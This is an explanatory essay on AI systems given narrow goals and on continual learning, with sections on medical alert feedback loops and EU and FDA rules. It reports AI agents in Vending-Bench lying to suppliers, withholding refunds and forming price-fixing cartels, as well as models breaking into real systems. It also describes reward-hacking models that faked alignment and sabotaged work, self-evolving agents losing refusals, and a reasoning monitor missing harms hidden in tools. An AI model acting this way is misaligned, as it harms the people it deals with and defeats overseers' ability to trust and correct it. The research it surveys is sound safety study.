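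The drawback is that a quantilizer can't do much better than the best ordinary actions. Mathematicians tried for more than 150 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis without succeeding, so a quantilizer that drew on their usual approaches would have needed an extremely small q to find a proof. But reducing q weakens the guarantee. If harm runs from 0 to 1 and the ordinary expected harm is 0.0001, a q of 0.0001 allows an expected harm of 1, the maximum, so the guarantee gives no protection.

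The guarantee also applies to each decision separately. With a limit of 0.01 per decision, the limit on total expected harm reaches 1 after 100 decisions. Ordinary behaviour would take 10,000 decisions to do that much expected harm. A quantilizer that works indefinitely will eventually do more harm than any fixed amount its owners will tolerate, unless its ordinary actions do no harm. The owners would have to set in advance how many decisions it may make before somebody reviews it.

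Continual learning can make this far worse if the machine updates its idea of what is ordinary from its own behaviour. Suppose it starts with human actions, picks from the best 1%, and then treats those choices as ordinary. When it picks from the best 1% of those, an action can be up to 10,000 times as likely as it was among people, and the limit on expected harm rises from 0.01 to 1. After a third round, an action can be up to a million times as likely. The machine follows the quantilizer's rule in every round, but it gets closer to being a maximiser each time. A quantilizer that learns in use therefore needs a list of ordinary actions that its own choices can't alter.

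## General models given one job for a long time

Maximisers and quantilizers follow exact rules, so people can prove theorems about them. Nobody wrote the rule a language model uses to choose its next action, so the best way to find out how one behaves with a single number to raise is to give it that job and watch. The models in these experiments can discuss contract law or write software, but they only have to keep a quantity steady, run a vending machine or look after somebody's diary. Their broad competence and narrow goal make them more like the imagined paperclip machine than a chess engine, though their reach is far smaller because they mostly act inside simulations.

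In some of the experiments the model keeps acting with fixed weights. In others the model learns, or the notes and tools around it change with experience. The difference matters because if a model with fixed weights starts behaving badly after hundreds of steps, changes to its weights can't be the cause.

### Holding a quantity in range

Many jobs call for the right amount of something rather than as much as possible. A patient may need insulin, for example, but too much is dangerous. *BioBlue*, by Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose (revised 2026), tests whether language models can do such jobs over a long run. The models keep acting throughout the run but don't update their weights.

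In one task, the model has to keep a quantity near a target, so an excess counts against it just as a shortage does. A harder version has several quantities, each with its own target. In another task, the quantities have no upper limit, but each additional unit of a quantity is worth less than the last, so the model does best by spreading its effort across them, as the clinic did with its two kinds of work.

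The models often did well for a while, then began to increase one quantity without limit, ignoring its target and the other quantities. They seldom recovered. Other runs went well to the end, so the models evidently could do the task. These failures occurred mainly when the models had several objectives to balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models appear able to handle limits and several goals, but have an underlying bias towards maximising one thing.

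These failures may have less dramatic explanations. A language model continues text, and a long record of the same action makes that action a likely continuation. A model that happened to choose "eat" several times in a row might keep choosing it for that reason alone, and so look like a maximiser without having any goal. A model might also lose track of the target in a long record and fall back on the most familiar kind of instruction, which is to get a higher score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose reply that the failures aren't just confusion, because they go in a particular direction. This answers the idea that the models were making random mistakes well, but repetition would also produce errors in one direction. Experimenters could separate the explanations by replacing the record with a short summary of the current state. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, repetition would be the more likely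 cause.

A pump that overfills a tank causes a flood whether it is maximising or repeating itself, but the right remedy depends on the cause. A target range helps only if the machine keeps following it, and *BioBlue* suggests that a language model might follow it for a while and then stop. A short test before release would probably miss this.

### A simulated year in business

The best-known long test of a general model with one number to raise is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that also puts AI systems in charge of real shops. The model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, so a model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The run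 ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

Andon Labs built several difficulties into the simulation. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, during which a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens.

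The instructions make maximising profit and the bank balance the primary goal, with the model "judged solely" on its balance after one year. The score is that balance averaged over several runs, so what happens to suppliers or customers counts only where it affects the balance. A refund late in the year costs money that the customer's goodwill has little time to earn back, so the score gives the model less and less reason to treat people well as the year goes on.

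The model's weights stay fixed throughout. It can adapt to some extent during a run by writing notes and setting reminders, but the benchmark mostly tests what a model does when it keeps acting. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another.

### Cartels, invented quotes and unpaid refunds

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, finished with an average of $8,018. It earned some of this by deceiving people. According to Claude World, it told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", while also buying from competitors, and got a 40 per cent discount. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. In the arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel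 After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

Unlike simple pricing algorithms, these models could recognise a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes reasoning in which a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, considered whether an agreement was "collusion" that somebody might report. It concluded that the simulation allowed the agreement, accepted it and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices.

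Otherwise, Opus 4.8 behaved much better than its predecessors. Andon Labs found none of the deception or attempts to gain power over competitors that it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and less price-fixing. Opus 4.8 also earned much less, but the reported reasons are mostly ordinary incompetence rather than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, often left its machine nearly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in a run. It did better when Andon Labs had it reason less. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to compress its records more often and lost more information.

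Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, returned to some of the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a plan to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so Fable could dictate its prices. Fable also invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier. In five arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is suggestive but not strong. Fable also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which explains part of the difference, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate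 prices was still more than twice as high.

Opus 5 set a record for the solo test in the summer, with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model broke 11 truces with rivals and paid customers $8.54 in refunds across its six arena games. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds.

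Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, got the others to agree and immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so the next day it also charged $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. Meanwhile, Opus 5 had begun selling stock to rivals at a discount on condition that they charged retail prices that suited it, and was planning a second vending machine although its job was to run one.

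Three newer models took the test in September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. This is sensible because models often misremember prices. All three lied to suppliers by this standard. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts "for months", although it had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked for $1.00 but been refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

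However, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. It also earned less than Opus 5, just as Opus 4.8 had earned less than Opus 4.7. But the figures for a wider range of models don't support a simple trade-off between profit and good conduct.

| Model | Average final balance, working alone | Reported conduct, alone or in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
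| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games; invented quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed a cartel, lied to suppliers and withheld refunds |
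| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and never accepted collusion |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and never lied. Deception may still have raised the earnings of the models that used it, since the invented soda price worked. But skill at finding suppliers and keeping the machine stocked made a bigger difference, and an owner who wanted more profit could get it from GPT-6 Astra without accepting any lies.

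This is evidence against a simple version of the warning about narrow goals, in which a capable enough system with one number to raise will do whatever raises it. The models had nearly the same job and the same score to maximise but behaved very differently, presumably because their developers had trained them differently. The incomplete-proxy theorem is consistent with this, because it describes a system that raises its proxy as far as possible, and none of these models did. Fable 5, for example, refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, although fraud could have paid.

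### The wording of the prompt

In at least some of these tests, the instructions also told the model to "Do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. A person given that order by an employer might reasonably suspect that lying was welcome. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the arena's prompt also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. In the Opus 5 test, every email to management, including complaints, got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

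So the misconduct was partly what the experimenters had asked for. This weakens the case that the models had formed bad intentions, but the result is still relevant to real businesses, where managers also set demanding targets and leave the limits unstated. When a manager tells an employee to do "whatever it takes", the manager usually means "work hard", and most employees know that this doesn't include fraud. A machine that takes the phrase more literally makes the mistake that critics of narrow goals fear.

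The wording also can't explain why some models lied and others didn't. The obvious experiment is to run the same model with and without the phrase, and then with an explicit ban on false statements and price-fixing. A ban may help. TechRepublic cites a different test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But like the protected hour in the clinic, a ban covers only the misconduct that somebody thought to list.

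### Did the models think it was real?

Many of the models realised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that lies to a supplier it knows is another program may only be bluffing, as a poker player does, and might be honest with real people.

Some of the evidence counts against this. In one run Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered an agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". A player who thinks nothing in the game matters doesn't need a cover story. But language models learn from a lot of writing about business scandals, so the cover story could be part of the role.

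Good conduct can also be less reassuring when a model detects that it is in a simulation. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it usually seemed to do so to avoid a penalty built into the simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had more often given ethical reasons. A model that behaves well because it suspects a penalty might behave worse where a penalty seems unlikely.

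Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the test provides separate observations more than a firm basis for ranking models. But he told reporters that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, while nobody has shown that current models do. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. So even if a model is honest outside simulations, it is safe only if it can tell when it is in the real world.

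### Agents that learn from their own work

None of the vending machine operators changed its weights, so these tests can't show what continual learning would add. Researchers have studied this in "self-evolving" agents, which use the results of earlier tasks to change themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four ways such an agent can change: through its weights, memory, tools and workflow (how it divides up a task).

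To test changes to the weights, the researchers examined models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems, or by inventing other planning tasks. The models had been given no harmful examples, but every one responded less safely to harmful requests after the training than before. The researchers also repeated the coding exercise for 200 steps with two models, measuring safety every ten steps. Safety tended downwards throughout the training, so the decline wasn't caused by one unlucky update. Another agent, which had trained itself to operate a computer, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

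One agent's weights stayed fixed while its memory grew. It worked through a standard set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. When it was given the strategies, it refused 54.4 per cent. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. This rise is less than half the fall in refusals, so many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't result in working harmful code.

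Memory caused another problem, which closely resembles overoptimisation. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which certain actions had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then repeated what had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. A customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested. A medical agent with a history of successfully calming patients told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers deliberately wrote a misleading pattern into these histories, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't show how often such patterns would arise in practice, though a model could easily learn from feedback scores that patients like reassurance.

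### Harmless memories and harmful requests

One objection to the software result is that long prompts can distract a model. The stored strategies might have weakened its refusals simply by taking up space. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this directly. Their agents kept fixed weights and stored short lessons from harmless tasks, such as finding things on websites or tidying a simulated house. For each new task x, the agent retrieved relevant lessons M(x) and the model answered

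y = π([x; M(x)])

where π is the unchanging model and the brackets mean that it reads the task and the lessons together. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and measured how often they succeeded. As a control, they removed the lessons and padded the system's instructions to the same length. These are the success rates for harmful requests to web-browsing agents:

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Padding of equal length |
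|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The padding made little difference, so the content of the lessons must account for most of the effect. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had become unsafe and found that the lessons were mostly about how to carry out a task. A memory of lighting a stove is harmless, but it also helps with a request to start a fire. Even a routine such as "open the cupboard, then put the object inside" seemed to push agents towards acting when they should have refused. A smaller share of cases mainly reflected greater competence rather than greater willingness to do harm, because the lessons just helped the agent format its commands correctly and so finish a harmful task it had previously failed at.

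In a test where the agents kept adding lessons as they worked, harmful requests succeeded more often almost immediately. The rates then levelled off, but no model became as safe as it was at the start. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Retrieving more lessons at a time also made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

This is a problem for gated updates. An engineer who checked each new lesson separately would approve them all, because none contains anything wrong. The check would have to cover how the whole agent behaves with its accumulated memory, including how it responds to requests unrelated to its usual work. A company might think such tests unnecessary for an agent that only tidies houses.

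Adding memories of refusals helped, but agents then began to refuse harmless requests too. Engineers could presumably improve on this by storing the reason for each refusal, or by keeping the refusal rules outside the memory that changes. The experiments are therefore evidence against only one way of learning, in which an agent reuses its successes indiscriminately.

### Comparing agents that learn with agents that don't

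In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler failures in a simulated personal assistant. The assistant had access to 89 files about a fictional person, including emails, finances and health records. Its weights stayed fixed, but depending on the version of the test, it could rewrite its operating rules, how it handled memory, or its reusable tools. In each of 48 sequences, it did five ordinary tasks and could change itself after feedback. The researchers then blocked further changes and gave it five tasks that it could complete safely, but in which its new habits might cause harm. An identical assistant that had never changed itself did the same five tasks.

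For example, an assistant preparing for a medical appointment might learn to gather everything relevant from the calendar, emails and insurance records. The same habit would be a serious breach of privacy if the next request came from an employer. One assistant built a tool that removed sensitive details only if the user selected that option.

Across three models and 720 tests, the assistants that changed themselves completed 47.2 per cent of the final tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the unchanged assistants. The changed assistants also failed on safety in 316 tests. The unchanged assistants had no safety failures, but this is because the researchers chose and rewrote the final tasks to find cases where the unchanged assistant was safe and the changed one wasn't.

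A fairer comparison uses all the candidate tasks that the search tried. The changed assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2 per cent), and the unchanged ones in 833 (24.3 per cent). Even this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the search kept revising tasks to produce such failures. Learning seems to have made the assistants less safe, but they often failed without it too.

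Changes to tools caused failures most often, in 55.8 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for changes to operating rules and 37.1 per cent for changes to memory. A faulty tool does the same damage each time the assistant runs it, regardless of the assistant's reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor to read that reasoning and block dangerous plans. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8 per cent of the harmful outputs that came from changed tools, because the fault was in the code and the reasoning could look harmless.

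Undoing such changes may be harder than preventing them. A person can delete a bad note, but by then the assistant may have turned it into a rule, built the rule into a tool and shared the tool with other agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, finds little evidence about how to repair these rules and tools, or about whether the unsafe influence returns once learning resumes. It also points out that success at a task shows an update is useful, but doesn't give the agent permission to reuse it everywhere. The assistant that learned to combine medical records had learned something true about medical appointments, but wrongly applied it to employers.

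### When training on one task changes the rest

Shao and colleagues distinguish the drift of self-evolving agents from emergent misalignment, in which researchers deliberately train a model on bad examples of one kind and it then behaves badly in general. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, a general model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has security holes, without warning the user. The weights stayed fixed after this training, so the experiment tested the effect of narrow training, not of learning during use.

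The model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggestions of dangerous activities for somebody who was bored, or claims that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were like this, while the original model gave none.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it in order to teach a class on security. This copy didn't become generally malicious. The earlier copy therefore probably generalised from something about the kind of assistant who would secretly give insecure code to a trusting user, rather than from the code itself.

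Later research supports this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI looked inside models with the problem and found a pattern of activity they associated with a "toxic persona", because it was also strong when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model behave worse, and weakening it made an affected model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely fixed the problem. On this view, a general model has learned to imitate many characters, and training can shift the whole character more easily than it can teach a single bad habit.

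Training a general model for one job is not a reliable way to make it safe. A chess engine plausibly fails only within its task, because it has no other behaviour to corrupt, but a general model keeps its other abilities, and training on the job can change how it uses them.

The follow-up most relevant to learning in use is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage when the researchers had it work on their own code. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some of its work as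 an agent.

The remedy that worked best was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider bad behaviour mostly disappeared. This fits the explanation about character, because a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to be an assistant that betrays people.

A real system that learns from its users could pick up such tricks without anybody planting them, as Composer did with its broken commands. If such habits can spread to other tasks, correcting the reward, as Cursor's engineers did, may not be enough. The engineers would also need to check whether the agent had become less honest in tasks where the faulty reward had never applied.

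## Learning in use in combat, manufacturing and medicine

Doctors, factory engineers and military commanders have good reasons to want machines that keep learning after release, because patients and treatments change, parts wear out, and enemies change tactics. But in all three fields a bad update can kill somebody, so regulators have to decide how much a machine may change after testers have approved it.

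### How a successful warning spoils its data

Many hospitals use software that estimates a patient's risk of dying, or of developing a condition such as sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), and warns doctors when the risk is high. If this software kept learning while in use, it would learn how the signs in a patient's record relate to what happens next.

These relationships can change quickly. In 2016 international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. During the first wave of COVID-19, the pattern of sepsis alerts changed so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and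 Trustworthy* (2025) describes simulations of such disruptions in which retrained sepsis models did better than unchanged ones. The argument that fixed policies degrade is therefore strong in hospitals.

The most likely side effect of retraining is that the software stops giving warnings that work. Suppose 100 patients a year have a certain sign, and 40 of them would die untreated. The software has learned this from old records, so it warns doctors about all 100. The doctors treat them and save 30 of the 40. At the end of the year, engineers retrain the software on that year's records, which show only 10 deaths among the 100 patients. The new version treats the sign as fairly harmless and gives no warning, so the next year's patients go untreated and 40 of them die.

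The records are accurate, but they answer the wrong question. Doctors need to know the risk to a patient whom nobody treats, and the records now give the risk to a patient whom somebody treats after a warning. If r is the untreated risk and e is the share of deaths that treatment prevents, the records show

observed risk = r(1 − e) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.1

The better the treatment works, the less necessary the warning looks.

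The number of deaths in later years depends on how the engineers retrain the software. Suppose it warns whenever its estimate is at least 20 per cent. If they use only the latest year's records, the warning returns after the year with 40 deaths and disappears after the next year, which has 10. This cycle repeats, with an average of 25 deaths a year. If they use all the records, starting with one year from before the software arrived, the warning lasts for three years, disappears in the fourth, and then disappears every third year, with a long-run average of about 20 deaths a year. This fits a finding in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* that retraining on the full history is more robust than updating on recent data alone. But a frozen version would have kept warning, with only 10 deaths a year.

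In practice, many doctors would keep treating a sign they had learned to fear, so the swings would be smaller. This habit protects patients less when the software relies on a combination of signs that no doctor would notice.

### Retraining in simulated hospitals

In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two hospital systems in New York and Boston. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes their three scenarios, and ACP Internist gives the results.

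In one scenario, a hospital used a model to predict deaths and then retrained it on the resulting records. After one retraining, the model lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity, so it gave more false alarms about patients who would have lived. In another, the hospital used a model that predicts acute kidney injury before building one to predict deaths. The second model had never influenced treatment, but it still lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity, because the kidney warnings had already changed which patients died. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by between 1 and 28 per cent.

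The size of these losses depends on the researchers' assumptions about how often doctors act on a warning and how well treatment works. The second scenario is worrying even if the true loss is small, because a company could follow a perfect procedure for updating its own model and still train it on data that a competitor's model had altered. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world". He recommends that hospitals record every patient whose care a prediction has influenced, since most proposed remedies depend on that information.

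The problem has already come up outside simulations. Scottish family doctors can see a score called SPARRA, which estimates a patient's risk of emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version and notes that doctors could already see the third version's scores. Some patients in newer records may therefore have stayed out of hospital because their doctors acted on those scores.

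### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can also alter the records in the opposite direction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. The model estimates a 9 per cent chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, engineers retrain the model, and it now predicts that similar patients have no chance of survival. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, nobody finds out, because no such patient has received it.

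The two kinds of loop have opposite effects on measured accuracy. Doctors prevented the deaths that the sepsis software predicted, which made its predictions look wrong. The ECMO model looks accurate because the hospital withheld the treatment that might have proved it wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies exactly which models can do harm while remaining accurate, and finds that when a model gets worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients, that may be a sign that it is helping. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* adds that the more successful a warning is at preventing harm, the more biased its measured performance becomes.

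This undermines an obvious safety check, in which the hospital accepts a new version of its software only if its predictions match last year's deaths better than the old version's do. In the example with 100 patients, the old version predicted 40 deaths, the new one predicts 10, and 10 patients died. The new version passes, and the following year 30 more people die than would have died under the old one. The check fails because the test data contain the same distortion as the training data.

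### Finding out the untreated risk

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires current data on patients whose doctors didn't see its predictions. A hospital can get this data by withholding the predictions for a few randomly chosen patients from their doctors.

If the hospital withheld the warnings from 10 of the 100 patients, about four of those 10 would die instead of one. The total would be 13 deaths a year, compared with an average of 25 from retraining on the latest records and 10 from a frozen version. Withholding warnings is therefore worthwhile only if the untreated risk is changing. Ten patients are also too few for a reliable estimate of that risk. In about one year in twenty, no more than one of them would die, and software that relied on that group alone would stop warning anyone.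 A larger group would give a better estimate, but more patients would die. The practice also becomes harder to defend once the warnings are part of standard care, as *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes.

Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that estimate a patient's risk separately for each possible treatment. In the example, such a model would put the risk at 40 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it, showing the doctor that treatment was worthwhile. But if doctors treat every patient with the sign, new records contain no untreated patients to learn from. Researchers then have to rely on older data or on strong assumptions about how treated and untreated patients differ. A trial that randomly assigned the software to some hospitals and not others would measure its benefit more reliably, but such trials can take years, and the software may be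 out of date by the end.

Software that reads images, as in the Swedish mammography trial, is less exposed to this problem because a biopsy can show whether a tumour was there, whoever noticed it first. The risk is greatest where the outcome comes long after the prediction and doctors can change the outcome in the meantime.

### Approving changes in advance

A company normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes an approved medical device. Under a law passed in 2022, it can ask the FDA to approve some future changes along with the device, by submitting a predetermined change control plan.

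In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks companies for a plan in three parts. In the first, the company describes the changes it intends to make. In the second, it sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version, including the result a version must achieve to pass. In the third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. If a new version follows the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without applying again. The plan doesn't cover a version that fails, or one that puts the device to a new medical use.

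The guidance covers gated updates, whether installed automatically or by people, and it allows different hospitals to have different versions. A machine can therefore keep adapting for years under a single plan.

Balcarcel and colleagues are right that approval before release isn't enough for models that change over time. But they go too far in calling such models a major regulatory challenge that nobody has addressed, since the FDA's plans address part of it. A plan for the sepsis software might allow yearly retraining and require each version to predict deaths accurately among a reserved group of patients. If those patients had all received treatment after a warning, the version that stops warning would pass. To catch this, the reserved group would have to include some patients treated without the software's help, or the test would have to account for the treatment.

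The European Union's AI Act (2024) also allows for learning in use, because it defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". For high-risk systems that continue to learn, a class that includes many medical devices, Article 15 requires developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against these "feedback loops". Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, but a change made through learning doesn't count as substantial if the developer specified it at the original assessment and recorded it in the technical documents.

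Article 43 works much like the FDA's plans. Article 15 correctly identifies the danger, but its wording fits the sepsis example badly. The first year's warnings weren't biased, since 40 of the patients really would have died. The doctors' success distorted the records. A sensible regulator would presumably apply the article anyway. A bigger gap is that Article 15 covers systems that keep learning after release. A company that sells a frozen model and replaces it every year might argue that the article doesn't apply, even though the replacement could contain the same error.

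Neither provision binds medical device makers yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July, postponed the main high-risk rules for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must follow the EU's existing medical device law.

### A controller that learns within fixed limits

A factory controller could learn how a worn joint responds, how a new batch of material behaves, or which settings use the least energy. Its owner would get less waste and fewer stoppages. The most likely side effect is harm to something the controller's score leaves out. For example, the controller might wear out a valve sooner or move an arm too close to a worker.

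Google's system for cooling its data centres is one of the best-documented industrial controllers that improved in use, although it runs a building and not a production line. Google DeepMind reported in 2018 that the system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chooses the one that should use the least energy within safety limits. It saved about 12 per cent of the energy used for cooling at first, and about 30 per cent after nine months, when it had more data to learn from.

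The learning system has several safeguards. It discards actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence. It checks the remaining ones against limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checks them against its own limits. The operators can take over at any time, and the cooling then runs on ordinary rules. Google also kept the controller within a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some of the possible savings.

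These limits, like the protected hour in the clinic's timetable, protect only what somebody thought to include. If switching a pump on and off more often saved energy but wore the pump out, nothing in the controller's score or limits would discourage it until somebody added pump wear to them.

Learned control has also worked in manufacturing. In early 2022, a controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Yokogawa's engineers had trained it beforehand by reinforcement learning on a simulator, so this is better evidence for learning before use than for learning that never stops.

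### Europe's rules for "self-evolving" machines

In December 2026 the European Union still applies its Machinery Directive of 2006. Its replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Some older accounts give 14 January because of a miscalculation in the version first published, which the EU corrected within a week, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains.

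The new regulation's strictest category includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, so an independent body must assess them before sale. A safety component is a part meant to protect people, such as software that stops a robot arm when somebody comes too close. Chainsaws are in a less strict category, in which a manufacturer can assess its own product if it follows the official standards. The difference is reasonable because engineers understand the dangers of chainsaws well and have much less experience with safety software that changes.

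The regulation also limits what any machine may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. The machine must not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during its "learning phase". A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The system must be able to record data on its safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. A log of safety-software versions must go back five years.

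A robot arm could therefore learn a quicker path between two points inside its cage, but it could not learn to reach outside the cage or to ignore the sensor on the door. The rule limits both the machine's task and its reach. It is more permissive than the FDA's approach in that the arm doesn't have to pass a new test after each small improvement, but the manufacturer has to show beforehand that nothing the arm might learn inside the cage is dangerous. This could be difficult, since a faster movement inside the cage might still throw a loose part out of it.

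Manufacturers don't yet know which machines count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks the term covers even networks that have stopped learning, because their behaviour evolved during training. This stretches the ordinary meaning, and Intertek benefits from a broad reading because it sells compliance services. But a cautious manufacturer might adopt it anyway, because the official guidance isn't finished. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the group writing the guidance had still not fully approved its draft on AI safety functions. The available chapter on control systems covers cybersecurity and record-keeping, but not the rule about the learning phase.

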